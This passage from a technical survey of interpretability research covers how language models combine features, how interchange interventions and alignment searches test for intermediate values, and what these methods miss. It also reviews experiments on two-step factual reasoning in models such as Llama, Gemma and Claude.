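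The subject heads add their contributions even when these are irrelevant to the question. For example, one promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This does little harm because the heads that promote countries don't promote "basketball".

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a test for whether a number is divisible by 6. The test adds one point if the number is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only when both conditions hold, so the test computes an AND. No weighting of the same two points could pick out the numbers divisible by exactly one of 2 and 3, which is an XOR.

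Recalling a fact has the same limit. Suppose one person was born in Germany and died in France, while another was born in France and died in Germany. The right answer is an XOR of the person and the relation. If a model computes the score of "Germany" minus the score of "France" by adding a value for the person to a value for the relation, it must get at least one of the four answers wrong. Adding subject and relation evidence works when the subject has only one attribute of the requested kind. The prompts in the Pythia experiment largely avoid the problem, because relations with the same kind of answer apply to different kinds of subject. For example, landmarks are "in" a country and people are "from" one.

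Facts that change over time do raise the problem, because two footballers can swap clubs. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The year affects the answer by changing the activations at the subject's last token and by reaching the final token directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn and measured the score of the right answer minus that of an answer for another year. The separate gains from the two routes added up to within 5% of their joint gain in three models and fell 7% short in the fourth.

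The contributions that appear to add up at this level are not themselves additive. If the year added a fixed "2010" vector to every subject, an average shift estimated from other subjects should reproduce its effect. In Niwa and colleagues' experiments, this average recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of the change depended on the particular combination of subject and year, so the subject route already contains something equivalent to a product term. The direct route also depends on a nonlinear step. Transferring only the signal that the final token reads from the year restored 37% to 49% of the difference between the two years' answers, but almost none of it when the researchers held the final token's MLP outputs fixed.

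Some contributions are negative. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that when a question has several correct answers, attention promotes the subject in the middle layers, then in deeper layers promotes new answers and suppresses those already given.

A network with an additive final stage can therefore still have dedicated features in earlier layers. To decide between the explanations, a researcher has to check both whether the contributions add up and what each one depends on.

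### Which tasks a sum can handle

| Task | Is a sum of separate parts enough? |
|---|---|
| Naming each part of a new combination | Yes, because each answer depends on one part |
| Detecting that two parts are both present | Yes, with a threshold |
| Recalling the only attribute of the right kind | Yes |
| Choosing among several attributes of the right kind | Not in general; the subject and the condition interact |
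| Deciding whether two parts match | No, because this is the negation of XOR |
| Telling which colour belongs to which shape | No, if the activations record only which parts are present |

The last task is known as binding. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. If the activations are the sum of one vector each for red, blue, square and circle, they are identical for the two pictures, and no readout can tell them apart. Separate vectors for "red square" and "blue circle" would solve this, but each is a conjunction of a colour and a shape. Uselis and colleagues explicitly leave binding and spatial relations out of their framework. Their theorem concerns whether a model can recognise a person and a cat in an unusual picture, not whether it can tell which one is sitting on the other.

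## Intervening on the suspected intermediate value

The stepwise and count networks for three-bit parity, described in the first section, give the same outputs for all eight inputs, so testing outputs on held-out combinations can't distinguish them. Decoding can't show which values a network uses either, because a probe can read a XOR b from a unit that has no effect on the output. To find out whether a network uses a value, a researcher has to change that value and see what happens to the output.

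Some philosophers ask for the same kind of evidence before they call a feature a representation. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they require that the feature play a causal role in the relevant behaviour and that the system use it in a way that explains the system's success.

### Moving one value between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out a three-step procedure. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with a named intermediate value, then picks a location where the network might store that value, such as one unit or the activations at one token. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention by running the network on a source input, recording the activations at that location, and substituting them at the same location while the network runs on a base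 input. Making the same substitution in the algorithm gives a predicted output to compare with the network's.

For example, a network might add three numbers, x, y and z. If it computes x + y first, replacing that sum in its run on the base input (1, 2, 3) with the sum from its run on the source input (4, 5, 6) should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

A network that computes y = (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c, where ⊕ is XOR, outputs 1 for both the base input (0,1,0) and the source input (1,1,1). In the base, a ⊕ b is 1 and c is 0, while in the source a ⊕ b is 0 and c is 1. If the network stores a ⊕ b separately, copying only that value from the source into the base should change the output to 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. Copying from a location that held only the final answer would leave the output at 1, because the answer is the same for both inputs.

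The stepwise network gives 0, as predicted, but so can networks that never compute a ⊕ b. A second pair of inputs distinguishes them from the stepwise network. With the base (0,0,0) and the source (0,1,1), moving the value of a ⊕ b from the source to the base should change the output from 0 to 1.

| Network | Activation replaced | First pair (prediction: 0) | Second pair (prediction: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
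| Stepwise, a ⊕ b first | a ⊕ b | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, b ⊕ c first | b ⊕ c | 0 | 0 |
| Count network, with s = a + b + c | relu(s − 1) | −3, read as 0 | −2, read as 0 |
| Lookup table | The unit for (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 |

Intervening at a different location in the count network would not make it match the hypothesis. Its hidden units respond identically to (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), so these two sources must have the same effect on any base, although the hypothesis predicts opposite outputs. The network can give only one output for each combination of base count and source count. Even if that output were always the one the hypothesis predicts more often, the network would match at most 40 of the 64 ordered pairs of base and source. The stepwise network matches all 64.

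### Scoring a partial match

Large networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This score needs a baseline. In the three-bit example, a unit with no effect on the output would score 50%, because a ⊕ b has the same value in the base and the source for 32 of the 64 pairs, and the hypothesis predicts no change for those pairs.

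Geiger and colleagues dealt with this by measuring success at each location only on input pairs where the hypothesis predicted a changed output. They tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, could tell if one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences were full of quantifiers, negations and modifiers. An algorithm labels the dataset by comparing matching phrases and combining the results in a tree, so the relation between two phrases is a natural intermediate value. After fine-tuning, BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, while a recurrent network got 46%.

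For each intermediate value, they tried swaps between every ordered pair of 1,000 examples at a range of locations, then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap gave the predicted result. These sets were much larger for BERT than for the recurrent network. The best location for the relation between the two object phrases was in the fourth layer, at an adjective's token. Interventions on this relation succeeded at only a few locations, but probes found it at nearly every location. Subtracting the probes' accuracy on a control task did not qualitatively change their results.

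This is good evidence that BERT uses the relation on some examples. But picking the largest consistent set also picks out the successes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how BERT handles the remaining examples.

### Removing the weights for one subroutine

A swap tests whether a location holds a particular value, while ablation (removing part of a network) tests only whether the network needs that part. Lepori and colleagues used ablation in their 2023 test of structural compositionality, introduced in the first section with the "inside" and "touching" shapes.

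They trained networks on odd-one-out tasks and then froze the weights. For each subroutine, such as detecting "inside", they learned a mask that kept some weights and set the rest to zero. They optimised the mask to solve that subroutine, with a penalty for each weight kept. To make gradient descent possible, they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and gradually pushed these numbers towards 0 or 1.

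Each mask produced two networks to test, one with only the selected weights and one with only the others. The odd image broke the "inside" part of the rule in half the tests and the "touching" part in the other half. If the network uses separate weights for the two parts, the "inside" weights alone should do better on the "inside" tests, and the remaining weights should do better on the "touching" tests.

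Each vision task combined two of three subroutines: whether one shape is inside another, whether shapes touch, and how many shapes there are. The language tasks used agreement between subject and verb, and between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to. Lepori and colleagues tested two residual networks (ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50) and a four-layer version of BERT. They excluded a Vision Transformer because it did not reach 90% accuracy on any task.

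Among the vision models, the clearest result came from ResNet50 on the task that paired "inside" with "number", where removing the weights for either subroutine mainly harmed that subroutine. When the task paired "number" with "touching", "touching" behaved like a separate part, but "number" seemed to be spread more widely. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language models but had no clear benefit in the vision models.

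The most important control used networks with random weights. Masking could also isolate a subnetwork for one subroutine in these networks, so finding one is not evidence that training created it. Ablation was better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. Removing the selected weights reduced random ResNets to chance on everything, and in random versions of BERT it often harmed the wrong subroutine.

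Some of the main results did not pass this control. ResNet50's results for "inside" and "touching", and for "number" when paired with "touching", did not differ significantly from those of random networks. The comparison also somewhat favours the trained networks, because Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings that produced the greatest separation in each trained network's validation data, then reused them on the random networks.

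### A truth probe and the answers it should explain

Ablation can also test whether the features behind a probe's score affect behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues. They told the model to label statements "True" or "False" and to answer incorrectly.

They described the activations at layer 20 with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.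 At other cut-offs, the overlap was 11% to 14%.

Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The averages over five runs with 16 features in every group were as follows.

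| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use what the probe found. But alignment with the probe is a poor way to judge individual features, because it ignores how active they are. The 12% overlap is also a weak measure of the gap between probe and behaviour, because sensitivity to a tiny change doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing a feature. The features with the highest sensitivity had little effect when removed.

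On statements not used for the rankings, the difference was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way. The shared features therefore push the model towards "True". But the experiment covers only one model and one layer, and it doesn't establish that the model works out the truth and then reverses it.

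### Searching for the location

If a value lies along a direction across many units, swapping individual units will miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search to find such directions. The method rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns a few of these to the intermediate value. It swaps those coordinates between two inputs, rotates the activations back and lets the network continue. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

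One of the original tests asked whether two pairs of items agreed in being the same or different:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

Each equals sign is a negated XOR, so the task has the same structure as stepwise parity. The search found an alignment with 100% interchange accuracy. It also reached 100% on a language model fine-tuned to judge pairs of sentences that differed in one word. The intermediate value in that task was whether the first word entailed the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", but this value turned out to break down into the identities of the two words.

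A location that holds only the parts can therefore get a perfect score. Replacing both a and b in the input of any parity network gives the output predicted for moving a ⊕ b, even though the network has not yet computed a ⊕ b at that point. To rule this out, the researcher should also try to move a or b alone within the suspected location. If either can be moved alone, the location still holds the parts.

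### A map that can align anything

The rotation in this search allows only linear features. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative without some such restriction. If the map can be any reversible function, then under a few assumptions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer has some pattern of activations for every possible output.

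The reason is that the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can calculate the intermediate value from them. After the swap, it can supply whatever activations make the network produce the predicted answer. This can't happen with the count network because it gives some different inputs identical activations, which breaks the first assumption.

In their experiments on a small network trained on the same-or-different task, linear maps aligned well in the early layers and much worse in the third. A researcher could have used that difference to infer where the network used the intermediate values. Nonlinear maps aligned nearly perfectly in all three layers, so they didn't show the difference. They also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

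Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on a task in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. Nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm for this task almost perfectly with models that had random weights. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map's score followed the model's progress much more closely.

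The objection has two main replies. First, the theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that a search with limited data can find one that works on new inputs. Second, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Testing maps on new names or held-out combinations therefore catches at least some that have memorised their answers.

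The other reply is to keep the map linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observed that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that used a nonlinear representation for a causal variable, although some features need several linear dimensions. This makes linear maps a sensible default, but it is weaker evidence that nonlinear variables are rare, since most searches have covered only linear ones.

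### A linear map can also create a feature

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can also give misleading results. In its thought experiment, a language model correctly chooses singular or plural verbs. Someone adds a unit that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing weights. They then search for a feature that no competent model of English should have, one that makes the verb singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones.

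A small calculation shows how the search can succeed. Let g be the new unit, with value 2 for feminine subjects and −2 for masculine ones. Let n be a unit that makes the verb plural when positive, and suppose every test sentence has a singular subject, so n is always −1. A 45-degree rotation replaces g and n with two coordinates proportional to g + n and g − n. Suppose we now replace only the g + n coordinate in a masculine base sentence with its value from a feminine source sentence.

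| | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (masculine) | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Singular |
| Source (feminine) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | Singular |
| After the swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Plural |

The swap turns a difference in g, which the network ignores, into a change in n, which it uses. The verb therefore becomes plural, as the false hypothesis predicts. Swapping in the other direction also gives the predicted result, as does a swap between two masculine sentences. The prediction fails only for a swap between two feminine sentences, which changes nothing and leaves the verb singular. Interchange accuracy is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for a swap that has no effect. Sutter and colleagues call a combination like g + n a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls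 the output.

A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced an alignment from gender to verb number in Pythia-1b. A less obvious case is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where a plausible intermediate value is whether to carry a one into the tens column. Rotations had failed to locate this value, but the more flexible map produced strong results at layer 20, using a two-dimensional plane.

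Sutter and colleagues then moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the tens digit changed only when activations moved along the other. In a plane they had fitted to ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms. Removing the carry plane from Llama's activations reduced its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The plane could therefore control the tens digit even though the model didn't rely on it much. The model may still compute a carry elsewhere or in another form.

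Running the search on a hypothesis that the network should not implement, such as the one about gender and verb number, gives a useful baseline. If that hypothesis scores as well as the serious one, the scores are little evidence that the network implements the serious one.

### More than one algorithm can pass

An XOR network can match more than one algorithm, even when the interventions swap ordinary units without a learned map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They took two algorithms that build XOR from different logic gates and tried every way of assigning the gates to groups of units. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

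As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is consistent with the idea that spare capacity allows many of the alternative alignments. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention doesn't by itself determine where each variable is represented.

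Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for changing a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the network computed a particular concept, because rival algorithms with different intermediate values can pass the same intervention tests. To tell them apart, a researcher needs interventions for which the algorithms would produce different outputs, like the second pair in the three-bit example.

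### Activations outside their normal range

After the swap in the gender example, g is 0, a value that no sentence produces. Swapping one unit in the count network also creates a state that no input produces, which explains why a network that normally outputs only 0 or 1 can output values such as −3. Later layers were not trained on such activations, so their response may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

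*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless from pernicious cases of this problem. An unusual activation is harmless if it differs from normal ones only in directions that don't affect behaviour, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network wouldn't otherwise use for those inputs.

Researchers disagree about how much unusual directions matter. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap links a direction that has no effect on the output with one that does but is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses those directions isn't necessarily wrong. Sutter and colleagues accept that ignored directions are not a reliable sign of error and instead ask whether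 the two directions are causally related in the model. Their cases also show that checking for unusual activations is not enough, because a swap can produce a state that the model reaches naturally, but from different inputs.

Steering experiments, which raise or lower a feature directly, can push it much further outside its normal range. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. The model then described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, but researchers would have to test it within its normal range to learn what it does there.

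### Backup pathways

An intervention can also fail to change the output even when the network uses the value. Suppose a parity network stores a ⊕ b in two units, and the next layer takes the larger of the two. For the base (0,1,0), both units are 1. Replacing one with the 0 from the source (1,1,1) leaves the larger value at 1, so the output doesn't change. Replacing both changes the output to 0, as predicted.

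Language models can behave similarly, because other components sometimes compensate when researchers remove one. For this reason, Sutter and colleagues treat the small loss of accuracy in Llama's addition as strong evidence that the carry plane is unused, but not as proof. In the two-unit example, swapping in the other direction would have revealed the effect, because changing either unit is enough to change the output when a ⊕ b is 0 in the base and 1 in the source. When a swap has no effect, it is therefore worth reversing the base and source, and changing several suspected copies together, before concluding that the network doesn't use the value.

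## Two-step questions in language models

The birth year of a book's author can be written as g(f(x)), where x is the book, f gives its author and g gives a person's birth year. The author is the intermediate value, like a XOR b in three-bit parity. A language model may compute the author on the way to the year, or reach the year without computing the author. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions*, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate value in 18 such tasks. Some map a book, film or song to a birth year. Others map a landmark to its country's capital, an English word to its antonym in Spanish, or a number x to 2(x + 100).

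Each prompt gave ten random input-answer pairs for a task, followed by a new input. For the book task, the prompts listed titles and years but not authors. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually left out any description of the two functions because it might bias the model towards computing them one at a time.

### The compositionality gap

A model can correctly name a book's author and give that person's birth year when asked separately, but still get the year wrong when given only the book's title. Press and colleagues described this compositionality gap in GPT-3 models in 2022. Among questions for which a model gets every step right separately, the gap is the share for which it gets the final answer wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured this gap on four tasks with 100 questions each.

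| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

For Llama 3, the gap did not narrow between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models can write out intermediate results before they answer, so their smaller gaps are little evidence about what a model can compute internally.

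Some of the gap probably arises because the task is hard to guess. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as model size increased, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. A gap of 39% therefore doesn't mean the model can't combine the two steps in 39% of cases.

### Reading earlier layers with the output layer

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to find out how models reach their correct answers. A language model's output layer scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the final activations by a matrix with one row per token. The logit lens applies this output layer to activations from an earlier layer. If "authentic" scores highly in a middle layer before the model answers "auténtico" for "bogus", the model probably found the antonym first and then translated it. Apart from a normalisation step, the lens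 is a set of linear readouts taken from the model's own weights. They need no training of their own, so they can't memorise labels as a probe can.

For each question, the researchers ranked the intermediate value among all vocabulary tokens, at every layer and every position from the start of the input to where the answer begins. They took the reciprocal of the best rank, so a value that ranked first somewhere scored 1 and one whose best rank was tenth scored 0.1. The main analysis used Llama 3 3B and only questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and step by step. Twelve tasks had at least ten such questions.

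The tasks differed sharply in whether the intermediate value was visible. In the antonym-to-Spanish task, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish answer, but in the task that goes from a film to its director's birth year, the director did not appear. Even two similar arithmetic tasks, adding 10 then doubling and adding 100 then doubling, gave different patterns. Khandelwal and Pavlick call processing "compositional" when the intermediate value is visible and "direct" or "idiomatic" when it is not.

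Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate value was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22, meaning that a linear fit accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy). In four other models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The analysis left out tasks that the model nearly always failed, which narrowed the range of accuracies and may have weakened the relationship. When the researchers pooled all the questions, the intermediate value was clearer for correct answers than for wrong ones. This difference was probably due to the mix of tasks, because within individual tasks the intermediate value was often visible for wrong answers too.

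In 82% of the questions, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and Khandelwal and Pavlick describe the distribution as bimodal. This is weaker evidence for two distinct mechanisms than it looks, because the scores in between correspond only to ranks 3 to 10 in Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If the best ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 88% of the scores would still fall outside that middle range. The difference between tasks is better evidence, since nearly all the antonym-to-Spanish questions had high scores and nearly all the film questions had low ones.

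### When one translation fits the whole task

In older word embeddings, adding one fixed vector to the position of a country often gives roughly the position of its capital. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a single vector v could do the same for a whole two-step task:

answer ≈ input + v.

Here Khandelwal and Pavlick represented the input as the average embedding of its tokens, and the answer as the output layer's row for its first token. They fitted v to 100 examples of each task and measured the cosine similarity between predictions and answers on the rest. The intermediate value tended to be weaker in tasks that the translation fitted better (r² = 0.65). The relationship also held in the four other models (r² between 0.61 and 0.75). They suggest that a model treats well-fitted tasks as basic functions that it learned whole, and composes functions only for the others.

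If a translation gave the right answers exactly, the task would require only a linear readout of the input embedding. The score of a candidate answer with output row w would be

w·(input + v) = w·input + w·v,

which is a value for the subject plus a value for the task, as in the additive recall of facts described earlier. This could work for some relations between words, but it is implausible for films and birth years. The average embedding of a title doesn't even preserve the order of its words, and it is hard to see how it could determine when the director was born. If the model really skips the director, it has probably memorised an association between each film and a year. That is closer to a lookup table than to a readout of features that were there for other reasons.

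A translation could still fit such a task fairly well if the answers resemble one another. The v with the smallest squared error is the average answer minus the average input, so adding it moves the inputs to the region where the answers lie. Cosine similarity can then be high even if the translation's outputs don't distinguish one year from another. Consistent with this, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a translation's fit to the second step alone also predicted the kind of processing (r² = 0.51), but the fit to the first step did not (r² = 0.02). Only the second step has the same answers as the whole task.

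A simple control would be to shuffle the answers among the inputs and measure the fit again. Shuffling the answers among the examples used for fitting leaves v unchanged, so any remaining similarity must come from the kind of answer and not from how inputs are paired with answers.

### Memorised answers and new facts

A model that answers from a memorised association between a film and a year should fail if the two never appeared together in its training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They also point out that a model may simply guess a frequent answer.

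Teaching the model an invented fact makes the test stricter. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts and then asking them two-step questions about those facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. A memorised answer can't explain that success, so these models can compose facts internally at least some of the time. They may still use memorised answers for questions about familiar films and books.

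Researchers could test the familiar cases by changing the second fact. Suppose they edit a model so that it gives a different birth year for a director. When asked for the birth year of the director of one of that person's films, the model should also change its answer if it identifies the director first, but its answer would stay the same if it stores a separate association for each film.

### What the logit lens can miss

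The output layer is fitted to the final activations, so it may miss values that earlier layers encode in other directions. To check this, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a second decoder, the token identity patchscope. They gave the model a prompt in which various tokens each appear twice in a row, and replaced the activations at the final position with those they wanted to decode. The pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever token the inserted activations represent. This decoder generally showed intermediate values in the same tasks as the first, but the relationship with the translation fit was much weaker (r² = 0.30).

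Names are a more serious problem. Both decoders score single tokens, so the researchers identified each value by its first token, which for the director Martin Scorsese might be just "Martin". A model could represent the director without making "Martin" a likely next word. Many antonyms are short, common words, so part of the contrast between the antonym and film tasks may come from how the decoders handle names.

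*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, shows how large this effect can be. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the score of each token at the current position or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 texts. This corrects for differences between layers. On two-step questions with single-token intermediate values, the Jacobian lens found only modestly more of those values than the logit lens did. On 126 questions with intermediate values of one to four tokens, its performance dropped sharply as the values got longer.

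A second method, which derives a direction for each whole word from passages that lead up to it, worked about equally well at every length. In one test, the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker* and swapped the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven. The answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the directions for the first tokens of the two names did not produce this change. The model may therefore have computed a director even when a lens that decodes single tokens detects none.

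Khandelwal and Pavlick also intervened on the values they had found. They took activations from one prompt, such as a request for a word's antonym in German, and inserted them into a prompt with the same first step but a different word and second step, such as a request for another word's antonym in Spanish. If the inserted activations carry the first word's antonym, the model should give that antonym in Spanish.

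For the antonym tasks, the original answer's score fell by 0.95 on average, while the predicted answer's score rose by 0.20. The score of the other prompt's own answer, the German one in this example, rose by 0.24. The inserted activations therefore carried the antonym along with something about the other task or its answer, and they disrupted the original answer much more than they produced the predicted one. The effects were smaller for tasks about products and companies, though they were larger in questions where the company had appeared in the lens's output than in those where it hadn't. This design can't test the clearest case of direct processing because no other task starts by finding a film's director.

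### A circuit that composes functions without encoding their meaning

A network can also use intermediate values that a search for f(x) would miss. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced how a small transformer applies functions it has just learned from its prompt. The task resembles the invented-language task in Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment. Letters stand for colours, and a function symbol between two letters specifies how to arrange their colours. Suppose B is blue, D is pink and the prompt says that "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. If A is red, then "A S B" should give blue, red, blue. The network solved 94% of 2,000 test problems, all with combinations of colours and functions absent from training.

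Its attention heads carry out three steps.

- They replace the colours in the example with positions. Pink came from D, the third symbol in "B S D", and blue came from B, the first, so S stands for the pattern third, first, third.
- They attach the same positions to the symbols in the question. In "A S B", red is first and blue is third.
- They go through the pattern and output the colour attached to each position, giving blue, red, blue.

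The intermediate values are positions, and the same procedure works for every function of this kind. Linear probes did no better than chance at identifying which function the network was applying, in all the activations the researchers tested. This differs from the function vectors described earlier, where a single direction can make a model perform a task. A failed probe alone is weak evidence that the network has no such direction, but the traced circuit offers an explanation for the failure. Each output colour in the example carries one position, so no single token needs to hold the whole function.

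An intervention confirmed that the network uses the positions. When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the two letters in the question, the main output head shifted its attention from the correct colour to the other one, as the algorithm predicts. Random shuffles had no systematic effect of this kind. Accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads do similar work and the swap didn't control all of them.

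The network also always treats the second symbol as the function, so writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced performance to chance. A second network, with more layers and functions of up to five arguments, developed a similar circuit and reached 96%. Tang and colleagues leave open whether large language models contain anything like it. The logit lens would probably show only colours in a network with this kind of circuit, even though the network composes functions step by step.

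### Finding the intermediate value and still failing

The weak link between accuracy and visible intermediate values is easier to understand in a network whose training data are fully known. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, each connecting one entity to another through a relation. Training included every individual fact, but the two-step questions in training used only one group of them, called the practised facts here. The researchers then tested the network on new two-step questions.

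| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Rises well after the training questions are learned, then becomes perfect |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later |
| Practised | Unpractised | Stays near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Stays near chance |

The logit lens showed the intermediate entity by layer 5. To test whether the network used it, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations there with activations from a different single fact that led to the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the network answer incorrectly. Later in training, the network still answered correctly after the replacement, and this change coincided with its improvement on new two-step questions. The network had come to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

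The failures come from the second step, in which the network has to look up a fact about the intermediate entity. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5 and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer fitted this conversion almost perfectly but fitted two-step questions much less well. The network can therefore learn to answer every single-fact question without its upper layers learning to look up facts that weren't used as a second step in training.

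Making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four fixed the problem, and the network then did well on all four kinds of question. In this looped design, the activations pass through the same layers twice, so the second pass can look up any fact that the first pass can.

This could also explain why models fail to combine two invented facts after fine-tuning. A familiar fact has probably appeared in many contexts, including some where the model had to use it as a second step, while the invented facts appeared only on their own.

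### Two or more steps in newer models

In larger models, the intermediate value often determines the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested three Claude models on 50 two-step prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all 50 prompts, swapping in a random alternative of the same kind produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

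The "ant" direction might have worked because it already contained some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. The swaps of intermediate values took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which is expected if the model finds the animal first and its number of legs afterwards. However, these prompts describe both steps, which may lead a model to compute them in order. The prompts with titles and years don't describe both steps, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

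A dedicated feature should also serve several later computations. The researchers tested this by swapping "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. Of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the predicted answer at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Country swaps nearly always worked, but number swaps never worked at normal strength. The prompts named the original item directly, so the experiment shows how a model uses a value but not that it computed one.

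The lens also found intermediate values that the model used for one task but not for another. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the activations both when the task was to name a famous author in that language and when it was to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in Spanish.

Language models seem to need large size or suitable training to take two steps without writing anything down. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more, with no later fine-tuning. The prompts gave three people's birth years and then stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing.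 The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 unrelated tokens were added to the prompt.

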